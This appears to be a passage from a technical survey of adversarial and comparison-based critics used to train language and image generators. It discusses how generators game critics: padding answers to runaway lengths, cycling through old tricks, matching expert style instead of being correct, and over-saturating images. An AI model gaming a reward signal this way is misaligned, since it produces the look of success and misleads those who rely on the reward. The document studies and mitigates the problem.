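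Cai and colleagues built Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO) to train models to reason on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically but experts' answers are plentiful. The generator writes out its reasoning and then an answer. The joint critic reasons about this answer and the expert's without seeing the generator's reasoning or being told which answer is the expert's. One network plays both roles, following different instructions, and GRPO trains it in both roles at once.

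Their starting point was a binary design. The critic reads one answer and calls it either "expert" or "policy" (their word for the generator), and earns 1 if it is right. The generator earns 1 if the critic calls its answer "expert", and 0 otherwise. The comparing version uses these rewards for mathematical tasks:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
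| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the generator's answer | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the critic gives one answer a probability c of being the expert's, where c is at least 0.5. Picking that answer earns c on average, and declaring a tie always earns 0.55. The critic therefore does best on average by declaring a tie when c is below 0.55 and picking the answer when c is above it.

Allowing ties removes a source of noise from the generator's training. Suppose the generator writes sixteen answers to one question, all exactly as good as the expert's. A critic that must choose will pick the generator's answer about half the time, so about eight answers receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0. Training then reinforces some answers and discourages others purely by chance. If the critic declares a tie each time, all sixteen receive 0.6, every advantage is zero, and the generator does not change. The rule still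 rewards misleading the critic more than matching the expert, since a win receives 1 and a tie only 0.6.

A critic too weak to reach the 55% confidence threshold on any pair does best by always declaring a tie, and then the generator learns nothing. This happened when Cai and colleagues removed the critic's written reasoning, and the critic ended up calling every pair a tie, whatever the quality of the answers.

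For poetry, Cai and colleagues set the critic's tie reward to 0.5, so declaring a tie never has a higher expected reward than guessing. The critic then has no incentive to declare a tie when it cannot tell the poems apart, and the noise from random guessing can return. The rewards of both the generator and the critic oscillated when the largest model was trained on poetry, but Cai and colleagues did not test whether the tie reward was the cause.

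### Results on puzzles, mathematics and poetry

Countdown is the make-24 puzzle, and DeepMath is a set of about 103,000 math problems. For poetry, the expert answers were human poems, and GPT-5 judged whether the generator's poem or the human poem was better. The generators were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

The table compares RARO with the best of four other methods that learn from experts' answers without an automatic check, and with reinforcement learning that uses one. The figures are the percentage of correct answers or, for poetry, the win rate against the human poem.

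| Task and model size | Untrained | Best method without a check | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 1.5B | 0.0 | 2.3 | 7.8 | – |
| Poetry, 3B | 0.0 | 6.6 | 17.2 | – |
| Poetry, 7B | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

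RARO nearly matched training with a real verifier on Countdown, where answers are easy to check, but scored about 7 to 10 points lower on DeepMath, where they are harder to check.

The generator also learned to search. In one example, it tried nineteen combinations of 19, 11, 48 and 6, rejected each as too high or too low, and found 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)) on the twentieth try. The expert data contained only final answers, so the generator learned this behaviour from the critic's rewards.

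### What the binary version lost

Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepMath system.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 41.3% ± 1.9 |
| Joint critic without the tie option | 38.6% ± 1.9 |
| Binary critic that reads one answer | 36.9% ± 1.9 |
| Joint critic without written reasoning | 35.9% ± 1.9 |

The full system scored 4.4 points above the binary version, but this gap overstates the effect of reading both answers, because the full system's critic can also declare a tie. The version that reads both answers but doesn't allow ties is a fairer comparison, and it scored 1.7 points above the binary version. Allowing ties added another 2.7 points. If the two effects are additive, allowing ties accounted for more of the gain than reading both answers.

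None of these steps is large enough to rule out chance. The test set had 635 problems, so 4.4 points is about 28 problems. If the two results are treated as independent, the difference has a standard error of about 2.7 points, and a gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. The two versions answered the same questions, which may make the comparison somewhat more precise. But the ± figures come from resampling the test problems and leave out variation between training runs. Including that variation would make the comparison less precise.

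The generator's reward also varied much more during training with the binary critic. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that the expert's answer anchors the critic, but the way they computed the reward offers a simpler explanation for part of the variation. Their binary critic gave a single sampled verdict, so an answer it rated 50% likely to be the expert's received a reward of either 1 or 0. Using the probability itself as the reward would give 0.5 every time, which would remove this sampling noise without a second text or a tie.

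After about 150 training steps, roughly 70% of the joint critic's verdicts were ties, but the trained generator solved only about 41% of the test problems. If it did about as well on the training problems, at least 29% of all pairs ended in a tie even though the generator's answer was wrong, which is about half of its wrong answers. The critic therefore missed many errors, or was not confident enough to act on them.

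The critic was still doing more than checking whether two answers matched. Cai and colleagues tried lowering the generator's reward for a tie from the usual 0.6 to 0.2, which gives a correct answer little reward if it usually ties. If the critic had picked at random whenever the answers differed, wrong answers would have received an average reward of 0.5, and the generator would have learned to give them. But accuracy on the validation problems was 40.8%, compared with 42.0% at the usual tie reward. Wrong answers must have won fewer than one comparison in five, or training would have favoured them.

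The printed verdicts suggest that the critic often evaluates each answer separately. Given two Countdown solutions, it works out that one equals 24 and the other 87. Given two values for an integral, it calculates the integral itself and picks the answer that matches. In both cases, a critic that saw only one answer could have judged it the same way. These are two selected examples, but they show that a joint critic need not rely on comparing the answers, even though its design allows it.

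There was no binary version for poetry, where comparison might matter most because a critic has no correct answer to calculate.

### A binary critic without a check

A later system weakens the argument that language models need comparison. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate binary critic with the ordinary binary loss. The critic reads a question and one answer, and outputs only a single token, meaning either "reference" or "generated". The generator's reward is the probability of the "reference" token, so it is a graded score rather than a sampled label.

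They tested it on three tasks with exact answers: multiplying four-digit numbers, writing arithmetic expressions into a small program, and deriving chemical formulas from a text code for molecules. Automatic checks measured the results but were not used to train the generator. With a capable enough critic and enough training, the generator matched one trained directly on the checks. On the programming task, the generator trained with a 32-billion-parameter critic outperformed the check-trained versions after 4,000 steps.

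A larger critic helped here, but not in GAD. One possible reason is that Bou and colleagues skipped critic updates whenever the critic's recent accuracy exceeded a set limit, which kept it from getting too far ahead of the generator. Such a limit is another way to maintain the balance between the two models that Chi and colleagues found important.

The tasks were narrower than DeepMath and the models were newer, so these results do not show that a binary critic would beat RARO's joint critic on equal terms. But a binary critic can provide the only reward for a reasoning model without training breaking down. The results are also evidence against attributing the poor result of RARO's binary version to a general weakness of binary critics.

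### Why ranking the teacher first can leave the student's answers unranked

A critic trained on comparisons learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's, but GRPO uses it to compare the student's own answers with each other. Cui and colleagues proved that the Bradley–Terry loss does not directly train the critic to tell those answers apart, and even favours giving them all the same score.

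Let t be the critic's score for the teacher's answer, r₁ to r_N its scores for the student's N answers to the same prompt, and m the average of those N scores. The loss for the prompt is the average of

f(r) = log(1 + e^(r − t))

over the student's scores. This is the same Bradley–Terry loss as before, since −log σ(t − r) equals log(1 + e^(r − t)). The proof holds t and m fixed:

1. The slope of f is σ(r − t), which increases as r increases. The curve therefore bends upwards everywhere.
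2. A curve of this kind lies above its tangent line except at the point where they touch. Taking the tangent at m gives f(r) ≥ f(m) + σ(m − t)(r − m), with equality only at r = m.
3. Average this over the student's scores. The differences r − m add up to zero, so the last term disappears and the average loss is at least f(m). This is Jensen's inequality.
4. The loss equals f(m) only if every score equals m.

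Suppose the critic scores the teacher's answer 2, and the student has written one good answer and one bad one. If the critic scores both student answers 0, the loss is 0.127. If it scores the good answer 1 and the bad one −1, the average is still 0 but the loss rises to 0.181, even though these scores are more informative.

Despite this result, the scores need not become equal in practice. Cui and colleagues point out that the teacher's score and the student's average also change during training. The ideal Bradley–Terry score also separates the student's answers, because it depends on how likely each one is under the teacher. A critic can approach that ideal by learning features that recur across many teacher answers. If the student's good answer shares those features, it gets a higher score than the bad one, even though no training pair compared the two.

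RARO's critic trained only on pairs of one expert answer and one generated answer, but its results show that such training can transfer well to ranking generated answers against each other. Cai and colleagues used the trained critic to run a knockout tournament among sixteen of the generator's answers to each DeepMath problem. Picking the winner raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.6% to 53.6%, and the largest model's from 57.8% to 68.4%.

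A binary critic has the same incentive to give all of the student's answers one score. Its loss on a generated text with score g is log(1 + e^g), which is the comparing critic's loss with t set to zero, so the proof applies unchanged.

### How often the scores are flat

Cui and colleagues measured the effect in a 1,500-step GAD run with a 3-billion-parameter student. The run produced 192,000 groups of eight answers. They counted a group as nearly flat if the standard deviation of its scores was below 15% of the standard deviation across all scores at that step.

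About 8.5% of GAD's groups were nearly flat. The share hardly changed over the run, at 8.6% in the first third, 8.7% in the second and 8.5% in the last. With a looser limit of 25%, about 15% of groups were nearly flat. Sampling more did little to reduce the share. For a smaller student, doubling the number of answers per prompt lowered it from 8.0% to 6.8%, and doubling the number of prompts per update left it at 7.9%.

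Groups of answers with nearly equal scores are a problem because GRPO magnifies small differences in score. If two answers score 0.50 and 0.52, and the critic's error on each can be as large as 0.02, the worse answer may have the higher score. GRPO then reinforces it as strongly as if the scores had been far apart.

Some flat groups are harmless, however. If a student writes the same answer eight times, the critic should give all eight the same score, and GRPO should get no training signal from them.

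### Spreading the scores

Cui and colleagues repaired GAD with two changes. The first adds a penalty to the critic's loss when a group's scores are too close together or unevenly spaced. The program sorts the group's eight scores and compares each with a target. The targets lie 0.16, 0.49, 0.89 and 1.53 above and below the group's average, at evenly spaced percentiles of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The penalty is the average squared distance between scores and targets, multiplied by 0.01. If all eight scores are equal, the average squared distance is 0.85.

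The second change is to the student's rewards. The program standardizes the scores within each group, as GRPO does, then raises the absolute value of each result to the power of 1.5 and keeps its sign. A value of 2 becomes 2.83, 1 stays at 1, and 0.5 shrinks to 0.35. GRPO then standardizes these values again, so answers that score far above or below average have more influence and near-average answers have less.

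With both changes, at most 1.9% of groups were nearly flat in any third of the run, and each of those consisted of eight identical answers, which cannot be ranked. The students also improved. In the table, a different judge, Qwen2.5-72B, scored answers to LMSYS prompts on the same scale as before.

| Student | Ordinary training | GAD | GAD with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 47.06 | 48.44 | 50.19 |
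| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45.43 | 46.05 | 47.36 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 45.99 | 46.51 | 49.07 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 43.04 | 42.57 | 44.68 |

These runs also independently test GAD, which again beat ordinary training for three of the four students but did slightly worse for the smallest. The repair added between 1.3 and 2.6 points, at least as much as Chi and colleagues gained on LMSYS by using the Bradley–Terry loss instead of the binary loss.

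The penalty contains no information about which answers are better. It pushes the critic's scores further apart in their existing order, whether or not that order is correct. Its effect when used alone was mixed. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, the scores were as follows.

| Version | After one adversarial pass | After two |
|---|---|---|
| GAD | 48.44 | 48.52 |
| Penalty only | 47.52 | 49.60 |
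| Power of 1.5 only | 48.88 | 48.95 |
| Both | 50.19 | 50.27 |

The penalty made the student worse after one pass but better after two. Cui and colleagues suggest that the penalty at first organizes the critic's scores without making the best answers stand out, and that the power of 1.5 makes those answers stand out.

The repaired version also beat GAD on tests that need no judge. On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers obey instructions about their form, the repaired 3-billion-parameter student passed the strict version of the test on 71.0% of prompts, compared with 68.4% for GAD. On 500 mathematics problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter student solved 46.4% before training, 39.8% after ordinary training on the teacher's chat answers, 44.0% after GAD and 49.6% after the repaired version. On LMSYS, GAD's 3-billion-parameter student wrote answers that averaged 438 tokens. The repaired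 student's answers averaged 328, almost the same as the teacher's 329, so the extra length was not necessary for a high score.

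## How generators exploit comparing critics during training

A ranking critic rewards a text for beating other texts. If the critic is frozen and separable, meaning that it scores each text on its own and then compares the scores, comparison doesn't change which text earns the highest reward. The text with the highest score also has the best chance of beating any reference text, so a trick that raises a text's score also raises its chance of winning.

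### The same best text under either reward

Let s(y) be the critic's score for a generated text y, and s(u) its score for a reference text u. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that y beats u is σ(s(y) − s(u)), where σ is the logistic function. The generator cannot change s(u), and σ is an increasing function, so raising s(y) raises the chance that y beats each reference, and therefore the average chance over any set of references.

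Suppose a frozen critic has learned to give longer answers higher scores. It scores a short correct answer at 1, the same answer with padding at 2, and a rambling answer at 4. Two reference answers score 1.5 and 3.

| Generated answer | Own score | Chance of beating the reference at 1.5 | Chance of beating the reference at 3 | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
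| Padded | 2 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Rambling | 4 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

The rambling answer comes first in every column. The argument takes the critic's scores as given. A critic trained on comparisons may learn scores with fewer flaws than a binary critic's, but rewarding the generator for winning comparisons does not remove any flaws that remain.

The argument does not cover joint critics, which don't give each text a single score. A joint critic could mark an answer down for being three times as long as the expert's, yet accept the same length when compared with a longer expert answer. A generator could still game a frozen joint critic. For a given prompt and reference, the critic's average reward for each possible answer is fixed, so the generator can search for the answer that wins most often, such as a phrase that beats most experts' answers.

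The argument also assumes that the critic's scores stay the same. If the critic keeps training and sees many rambling answers from the generator, it should give them lower scores, and some other answer will score highest.

A limit on how far the generator may move can also make the two rewards behave differently. Many systems subtract a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the generator's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Cai and colleagues prove that the best generator under this penalty gives each text a probability proportional to

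π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the text's probability under the starting model and r(y) is its reward. The proof rewrites the penalized reward as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the generator and this distribution. That divergence is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so the generator does best by matching it.

Suppose the starting model writes the short answer 90% of the time, the padded one 9% and the rambling one 1%. The table shows how often the best generator would write the rambling answer.

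| Penalty weight β | Reward is the score | Reward is the average chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 1.7% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 68% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When the penalty is strong, the probability of winning a comparison is a much safer reward than a score, because it cannot exceed 1 and a score has no upper limit. A binary critic's probability is also capped at 1, so this protection does not depend on comparison, and it disappears when the penalty is weak. Chi et al. and Cai et al. both set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.001, so the limited number of training steps probably restrains their generators more than the penalty does.

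### Frozen critics and runaway length

In the experiment where a student gamed a frozen critic, Chi and colleagues first trained the student on the teacher's answers for one pass through the data. They then stopped updating the student, trained the critic on the student's output for two passes, froze the critic and began reinforcement learning. They do not name the critic's loss for this run, but it was presumably their default, the Bradley–Terry loss. The runaway answers were up to 1,300 tokens long, close to the limit of 1,536.

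The run with a co-trained critic lasted about 2,400 steps, including the warm-up, without reward hacking. The two critics also differed in their early training, because only the frozen one was trained for two passes to recognize a single unchanging student.

Co-training may not have fully removed the incentive to write longer answers. On LMSYS prompts, the five students' answers were 11% to 36% longer after GAD than before. Across the five students and four test sets, answers grew in 18 of 20 combinations. Chi and colleagues saved a checkpoint of each student every 50 steps and reported the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those with answers of acceptable length. Because they selected checkpoints partly by length, the evidence that length did not grow out of control comes from the training curve rather than the final answer lengths.

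Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, studied the same failure with better controls and a binary critic. Their critic, PARED, takes only eight numbers as input: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, five numbers describing the answer's topics, and the answer's length. PARED is a logistic classifier that uses these numbers, their squares and their products, so anyone can inspect the weight it gives to each.

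GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 expert answers, half for adults and half for children, averaging 532 tokens. Wiliński and colleagues first trained the generator, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, on these answers. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in two separate runs, one against a frozen critic and the other against a critic that was regularly refitted. Both critics used the same features and were initially fitted the same way.

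| | Frozen critic | Refitted critic |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, first 50 steps | 574 tokens | 553 tokens |
| Average answer length, last 50 steps | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
| Chance that an expert answer outscores a generated one | 0.076 | about 0.54 |
| Win rate against the untrained model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

The critic's weights show why longer answers scored better. For an adult's answer rated 8 out of 10 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness, going from 574 to 1,480 tokens makes the critic's odds that an expert wrote it about 16 times as high. This calculation leaves out the terms that combine length with topic.

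The frozen critic in the third row of the table learned from labels and scored each answer alone. By the end of training, it scored the generator's answers above the experts' in about 92% of pairs, so rewarding the generator for beating expert answers would have favoured the same long answers.

Gaming the critic also undid earlier learning. After ordinary training alone, the generator won 79.0% of its comparisons with the untrained model, so training against the frozen critic made it considerably worse. The generator trained against the refitted critic won 84.2% of comparisons with the one trained against the frozen critic. A language model judged all comparisons, and the win rates exclude ties. The margins are large, but Wiliński and colleagues note that their error estimates leave out variation between training runs.

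Freezing did not always lead to runaway length. When the generator started from the untrained model, its answers stayed close to the experts' in length under both critics, and a direct comparison between the two generators was inconclusive. The lengths may have stayed close because an untrained generator differs from the experts in many ways, so the critic's weights reflect real differences. After ordinary training, by contrast, expert answers outscored generated ones only about 52% of the time even at the start, so the critic had little left to detect, but its weights still determined the direction in which the generator changed.

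Once length was removed from the critic's features, it mattered much less whether the critic was frozen or refitted. Starting from the ordinarily trained generator, the win rate was 83.7% with a frozen critic and 84.6% with a refitted one. For this critic, leaving out the exploitable feature worked about as well as continual refitting. This is harder to do with a neural critic that reads the full text, because it can infer length and much else from the text.

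Refitting the critic also did not bring the generator closer to the experts overall. When training with the refitted critic started from the ordinarily trained model, one measure of the distance between the generator's and the experts' features rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236, partly because the answers grew longer. Yet the critic's ability to tell the generator's answers from the experts' stayed near chance. A critic that does no better than guessing may therefore be missing a real difference.

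Damani and colleagues also trained their binary critic alongside the generator, but this was not enough to stop the generator from gaming it. Wiliński and colleagues report that critics that read whole stories exploited length and destabilized training, while critics that read summarized features were more stable.

### Cycling between old tricks

Unlike a frozen critic, a co-trained critic that learns only from the newest answers can lose its ability to recognize a trick that the generator has stopped using. The generator can then exploit the same trick again.

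RARO uses a joint critic. Half of the critic's training examples normally come from a replay buffer of all past pairs of expert and generated answers, and the other half come from the newest answers. When Cai and colleagues removed the buffer, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps. They concluded that the generator was cycling through patterns that briefly fooled the critic. Eventually the critic labeled every pair a tie, and the generator stopped learning.

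Accuracy on DeepMath was 41.3% with the buffer and 35.4% without it, the largest drop from removing any one component. If the choice of test problems were the only source of error, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in forty. The 35.4% figure may understate the damage from removing the buffer, because Cai and colleagues tested the checkpoint that did best on validation problems, not the final, collapsed model.

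This result shows that reading both answers does not prevent gaming. The joint critic still needed old examples to keep resisting old tricks.

The buffer was not always enough, since RARO's rewards oscillated during poetry training even with it in place. The score on validation poems also oscillated, though it generally rose. Cai and colleagues suggest that some of this may reflect real ambiguity, since a poem can be good in several styles. Without a correct answer to check against, it is hard to tell whether a generator is trying another valid style or exploiting the critic's latest preference.

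### Training the critic on past comparisons

Ma and colleagues tested a similar remedy, which they call persistent negatives, for GAD's separable critic. They keep a pool of past comparisons, each containing a prompt, the teacher's answer and an earlier answer by the student. Once the pool is full, half of every critic batch comes from it. These old comparisons replace new ones in the batch, so the critic gets no more training than in ordinary GAD. The student still learns only from its newest answers.

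Suppose a student can give a correct answer, a false one or an unhelpful refusal, and after an update it switches from false answers to refusals. A critic trained only on new answers then gets few false examples, although the student could easily return to giving false answers. The pool keeps some of the earlier false answers in the critic's training.

The benefit follows from how the loss adds up. With half of each batch from the pool,

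pooled loss = ½ × loss on new comparisons + ½ × loss on old comparisons.

Neither loss can be negative, so the loss on old comparisons is at most twice the pooled loss. If training reduces the pooled loss to 0.2, the loss on old comparisons is at most 0.4. Training a critic only on new comparisons doesn't limit its loss on old ones in this way.

Old comparisons also make the critic react less to the student's latest change. In the earlier example, the teacher gave answer A 80% of the time and the student gave it 20% of the time, so the ideal score gap between A and B was 2.77. If the student used to give both answers equally often, mixing in those old answers makes the critic train on student answers that are 35% A and 65% B, and the gap shrinks to 2.01. The critic still prefers A, but less strongly. With too large a share of very old answers, it would start to behave like a frozen critic.

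Ma and colleagues prove that the pool brings the critic's rewards closer to the ideal if it reduces random error by more than the bias that old answers add. This condition nearly assumes the conclusion, so the case for the pool depends mainly on the experiments.

In these, three language models judged the answers of two students. The table gives averages over four test sets, and 50 again means parity with a reference answer.

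| Student | Judge | GAD | With persistent negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Gemma-3-27B | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Gemma-3-27B | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The new method scored higher than GAD in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set, but these results are not independent because they share students and prompts. Ma and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds per student, starting both methods from the same checkpoint each time. Three seeds are better than the single runs common in this literature, but too few to estimate the effect precisely.

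They also measured how often the critic scored the teacher's answer above the student's newest one, just before each critic update. The average was 89% for GAD and 90% with the pool. Over 748 updates, GAD's critic fell below 50% six times, with a low of 41%, while the critic with the pool did so once, at 46%. Below 50%, the critic scores the student's answer above the teacher's more often than the reverse, as one would expect if the student had found something the critic could not yet recognize. But these figures come from one run of each method, and the two critics scored answers from different students, so the difference may not be due to the critics alone.

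The gains in judged quality aren't direct evidence that the students gamed their critics less. But the pool did change the rewards. When the two final critics scored the same eight answers to each of 128 prompts, the average correlation between their rankings was 0.80. The rankings were mostly similar, but the two critics would still have trained a student somewhat differently.

The pool also holds only 4,096 comparisons, which covers 16 training steps, whereas RARO's buffer keeps everything. If a student returned to an old trick after 100 steps, the critic would not have trained on that trick for more than 80 steps. The pool may help mainly by smoothing out sudden changes, and handling longer cycles like RARO's would probably require a pool that covers more steps.

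### Critics that learn style

The labels can also give the generator a way to game the critic. A critic that learns to separate expert text from generated text will use any difference between them, including differences unrelated to quality. If the experts always show their work in numbered steps and the generator does not, numbered steps become a reliable sign of expert text.

Suppose experts are right 95% of the time and use a certain format 90% of the time, while the generator is right 80% of the time and uses the format 10% of the time. If format and correctness are independent, the ideal critic's score is the sum of the two features' log-density ratios.

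| Answer | Score at first | Score after the generator uses the format as often as the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Right, in the experts' format | 2.37 | 0.17 |
| Wrong, in the experts' format | 0.81 | −1.39 |
| Right, in another format | −2.03 | 0.17 |
| Wrong, in another format | −3.58 | −1.39 |

At first, a wrong answer in the right format scores far above a right answer in the wrong format. The Bradley–Terry loss would not help, because its ideal scores differ by the same amounts. Co-training could help, since the format stops affecting the score once the generator has copied it. But real text has many stylistic features, and the generator may never match them all.

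Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the problem by changing the labels for a binary critic that judges written-out reasoning. The positive examples are expert solutions and any generator solutions that reach the expert's final answer. The negative examples are the generator's other solutions and copies of expert solutions with deliberate errors, such as a changed number or a plus sign in place of a minus. Both groups contain text in the expert's style and in the generator's, so style alone is a poor guide to the label.

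With labels based only on who wrote the solution, a 3-billion-parameter generator solved 31% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Labels based on the final answer raised this to 56%. Adding the altered expert solutions left accuracy between 56% and 58%, but made the critic better at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones.

The reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 with source labels to 0.47 with answer-based labels, and to 0.54 when the altered solutions were added. Its correlation with format fell from 0.28 to 0.11. These changes support the explanation that the original critic was rewarding style.

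Training the critic alongside the generator did not solve the problem in this case, even though Fanconi and colleagues updated the critic three times for every generator update and kept a replay buffer of the 50 most recent batches. In a separate test, limiting the size of the rewards made little difference. A similar generator solved 58% of the problems without limits and between 52% and 58% with them.

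The new labels may have improved the critic by giving it information about correctness, not only by making style less useful. Each GSM8K problem has one correct number, so checking whether the generator's answer matches the expert's is nearly the same as checking whether it is right. This method is hard to transfer to poems or open-ended conversation, where two good answers may not agree on anything that a program can compare.

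A ranking critic could use the same information by training on pairs of generated answers in which one matches the expert's final answer and the other does not. This would also train it to distinguish the generator's own answers from one another, which GAD's comparisons with the teacher do not do directly.

Whether learning a style counts as a shortcut depends on the purpose of training. GAD's students are supposed to imitate a teacher, and Chi and colleagues present it as a success that they learn the teacher's overall style. A student trained with GAD shared fewer short word sequences with the teacher than one trained the ordinary way, but received higher ratings from GPT-4o. Matching the teacher's style is part of the task here, although it could still hide mistakes in the content.

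Training curves alone may not show that the reward has stopped tracking the task. Fanconi and colleagues note that a rising reward, or a critic whose accuracy falls towards 50%, is a good sign only if the generator also solves more problems. They saw the reward stop tracking the task most often when the critic scored every token. With such a critic, a 7-billion-parameter generator solved 38.4% of GSM8K problems, compared with 85.8% when the critic scored only the finished solution. They attribute this to errors in the many individual scores.

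### Separating comparison from co-training

These experiments cover most combinations of critic type and training schedule, but in different papers.

| Critic | Frozen | Co-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Wiliński and colleagues: runaway length from one of two starting points | Wiliński and colleagues: no runaway length; Fanconi and colleagues: reward for style with source labels |
| Separable, trained on comparisons | Chi and colleagues: runaway length | Chi and colleagues: no runaway length; Ma and colleagues: better results with old comparisons |
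| Joint | – | Cai and colleagues: cycling without a replay buffer |

None of these five papers tests both binary and ranking critics, each frozen and co-trained. Chi and colleagues come closest, but they compared the two losses only with co-trained critics, and their frozen critic presumably used only the Bradley–Terry loss. They also compared the losses by the quality of the answers, not by how soon the generator began gaming the critic.

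Comparing results across papers cannot fill this gap. PARED's critic takes eight numbers as input and GAD's takes whole answers, so any difference in how quickly a generator games them could come from their inputs. Their generators, prompts and expert answers also differ. Runaway length occurs with both kinds of frozen critic, which fits the argument that comparison alone removes no exploit, but does not show whether one kind would take longer to game.

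A direct test would train the same student against binary and Bradley–Terry critics built on the same network, with a frozen and a co-trained version of each. All four critics would need equal training before the student's first update, and their rewards would need to be on the same scale. Tracking answer length and an independent measure of quality over several seeds would show whether the critic's loss affects when gaming starts. A frozen joint critic would be a useful fifth condition, because the argument about separable scores gives no basis for predicting how long it would last before the student gamed it.

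## Comparisons and scores from a fixed judge

Some studies use a judge that never trains on the generator's outputs to compare them. Developers either train this judge beforehand on people's preferences or use a general-purpose language model. The judge rates quality, usually by comparing several outputs of one generator, whereas an adversarial critic rates resemblance to reference text. Unlike a co-trained critic, the judge cannot adapt when the generator finds a way to game it.

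These studies can show whether a generator exploits a flawed judge less when it is rewarded for winning comparisons instead of for high scores, but not whether comparison helps an adversarial critic. If the judge scores each output alone, comparison can only change how quickly training reaches the same best output, as with any frozen separable critic. A judge that evaluates two outputs together may also rate them differently than it would separately.

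### Win rates in place of scores

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train an image generator with two scorers that rate each image alone. With each scorer, the scores kept rising while the images got worse. With HPSv2, image quality collapsed at around step 160 and the images became severely over-saturated. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

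Wang and colleagues blame an "illusory advantage". Images made from the same prompt look alike, so a scorer gives them nearly equal scores, and GRPO's normalization magnifies gaps that may be only noise or a quirk of the scorer. For example, if four images score 3.10, 3.11, 3.12 and 3.13, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34.

In Pref-GRPO, a judge compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, called its win rate. If the judge ranked the four images in the same order, their win rates would be 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Wang and colleagues argue that this wider spread makes the rewards more reliable. But Pref-GRPO then standardizes the win rates, as GRPO does with scores. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.37, so the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34.

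The wider spread therefore cannot explain an improvement by itself. Win rates do not remove noise either. If a judge picked winners at random among eight identical images, the images' win rates would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.19, and standardization would turn these differences into full-sized advantages.

Win rates do limit the reward for an outlier. If the fourth image scored 3.40, its advantage would be 1.73 with scores but would stay at 1.34 with win rates. In a group of eight, an image's advantage can reach 2.65 with scores, while the winner of a consistent ranking gets 1.53 with win rates. A generator that found a trick with a very high score would still learn it from win rates, but more slowly.

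Wang and colleagues also tested win rates calculated from UnifiedReward's own scores, which changes the reward without changing the judge. The table shows results on two tests of how well images match their prompts.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
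| Win rates from a pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Switching to win rates added 0.7 points on UniGenBench, and switching to the pairwise judge added another 5.1. The pairwise judge is a different model that generates written reasoning before choosing, so the larger gain may not come from comparing two images directly. Wang and colleagues report that win rates from the same scorer removed much of the drift toward dark images. This is the most direct evidence that the form of the reward can reduce gaming, but it is based on sample images for one scorer.

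The generator trained on HPSv2 scored higher than the original on all three automatic image-quality measures not used in training, even though its pictures were visibly over-saturated. Pref-GRPO's higher scores on the same measures therefore don't rule out subtler gaming.

*ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of reward on videos of unusual driving scenes, such as a car spinning on the spot. Its pairwise judge compares pictures of the same vehicle cut from two videos, and it learned from pairs in which one picture was deliberately worse. The scorer uses the same image network and was trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. The judge picked the better picture 95% of the time and the scorer 91%. The design may have handicapped the scorer, because its scores lie between 0 and 1, so the highest probability it can give any preference is σ(1) = 0.73, however clear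 the difference.

For each scene, the generator made 16 videos, and the judge compared all 120 pairs. A win counted only if the judge gave it a probability above 0.85, which filters out near ties. Zhang and colleagues trained one generator on win rates and another on scores, using five scenes and 200 steps for each. They report better vehicle shapes, textures and lighting with win rates, and occasional signs of gaming with scores. Their evidence for this comparison is a set of pictures. They also plotted the main system's progress over training, but the plotted scores came from the same judge as the rewards, so the curves could not reveal gaming.

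### Tests on text

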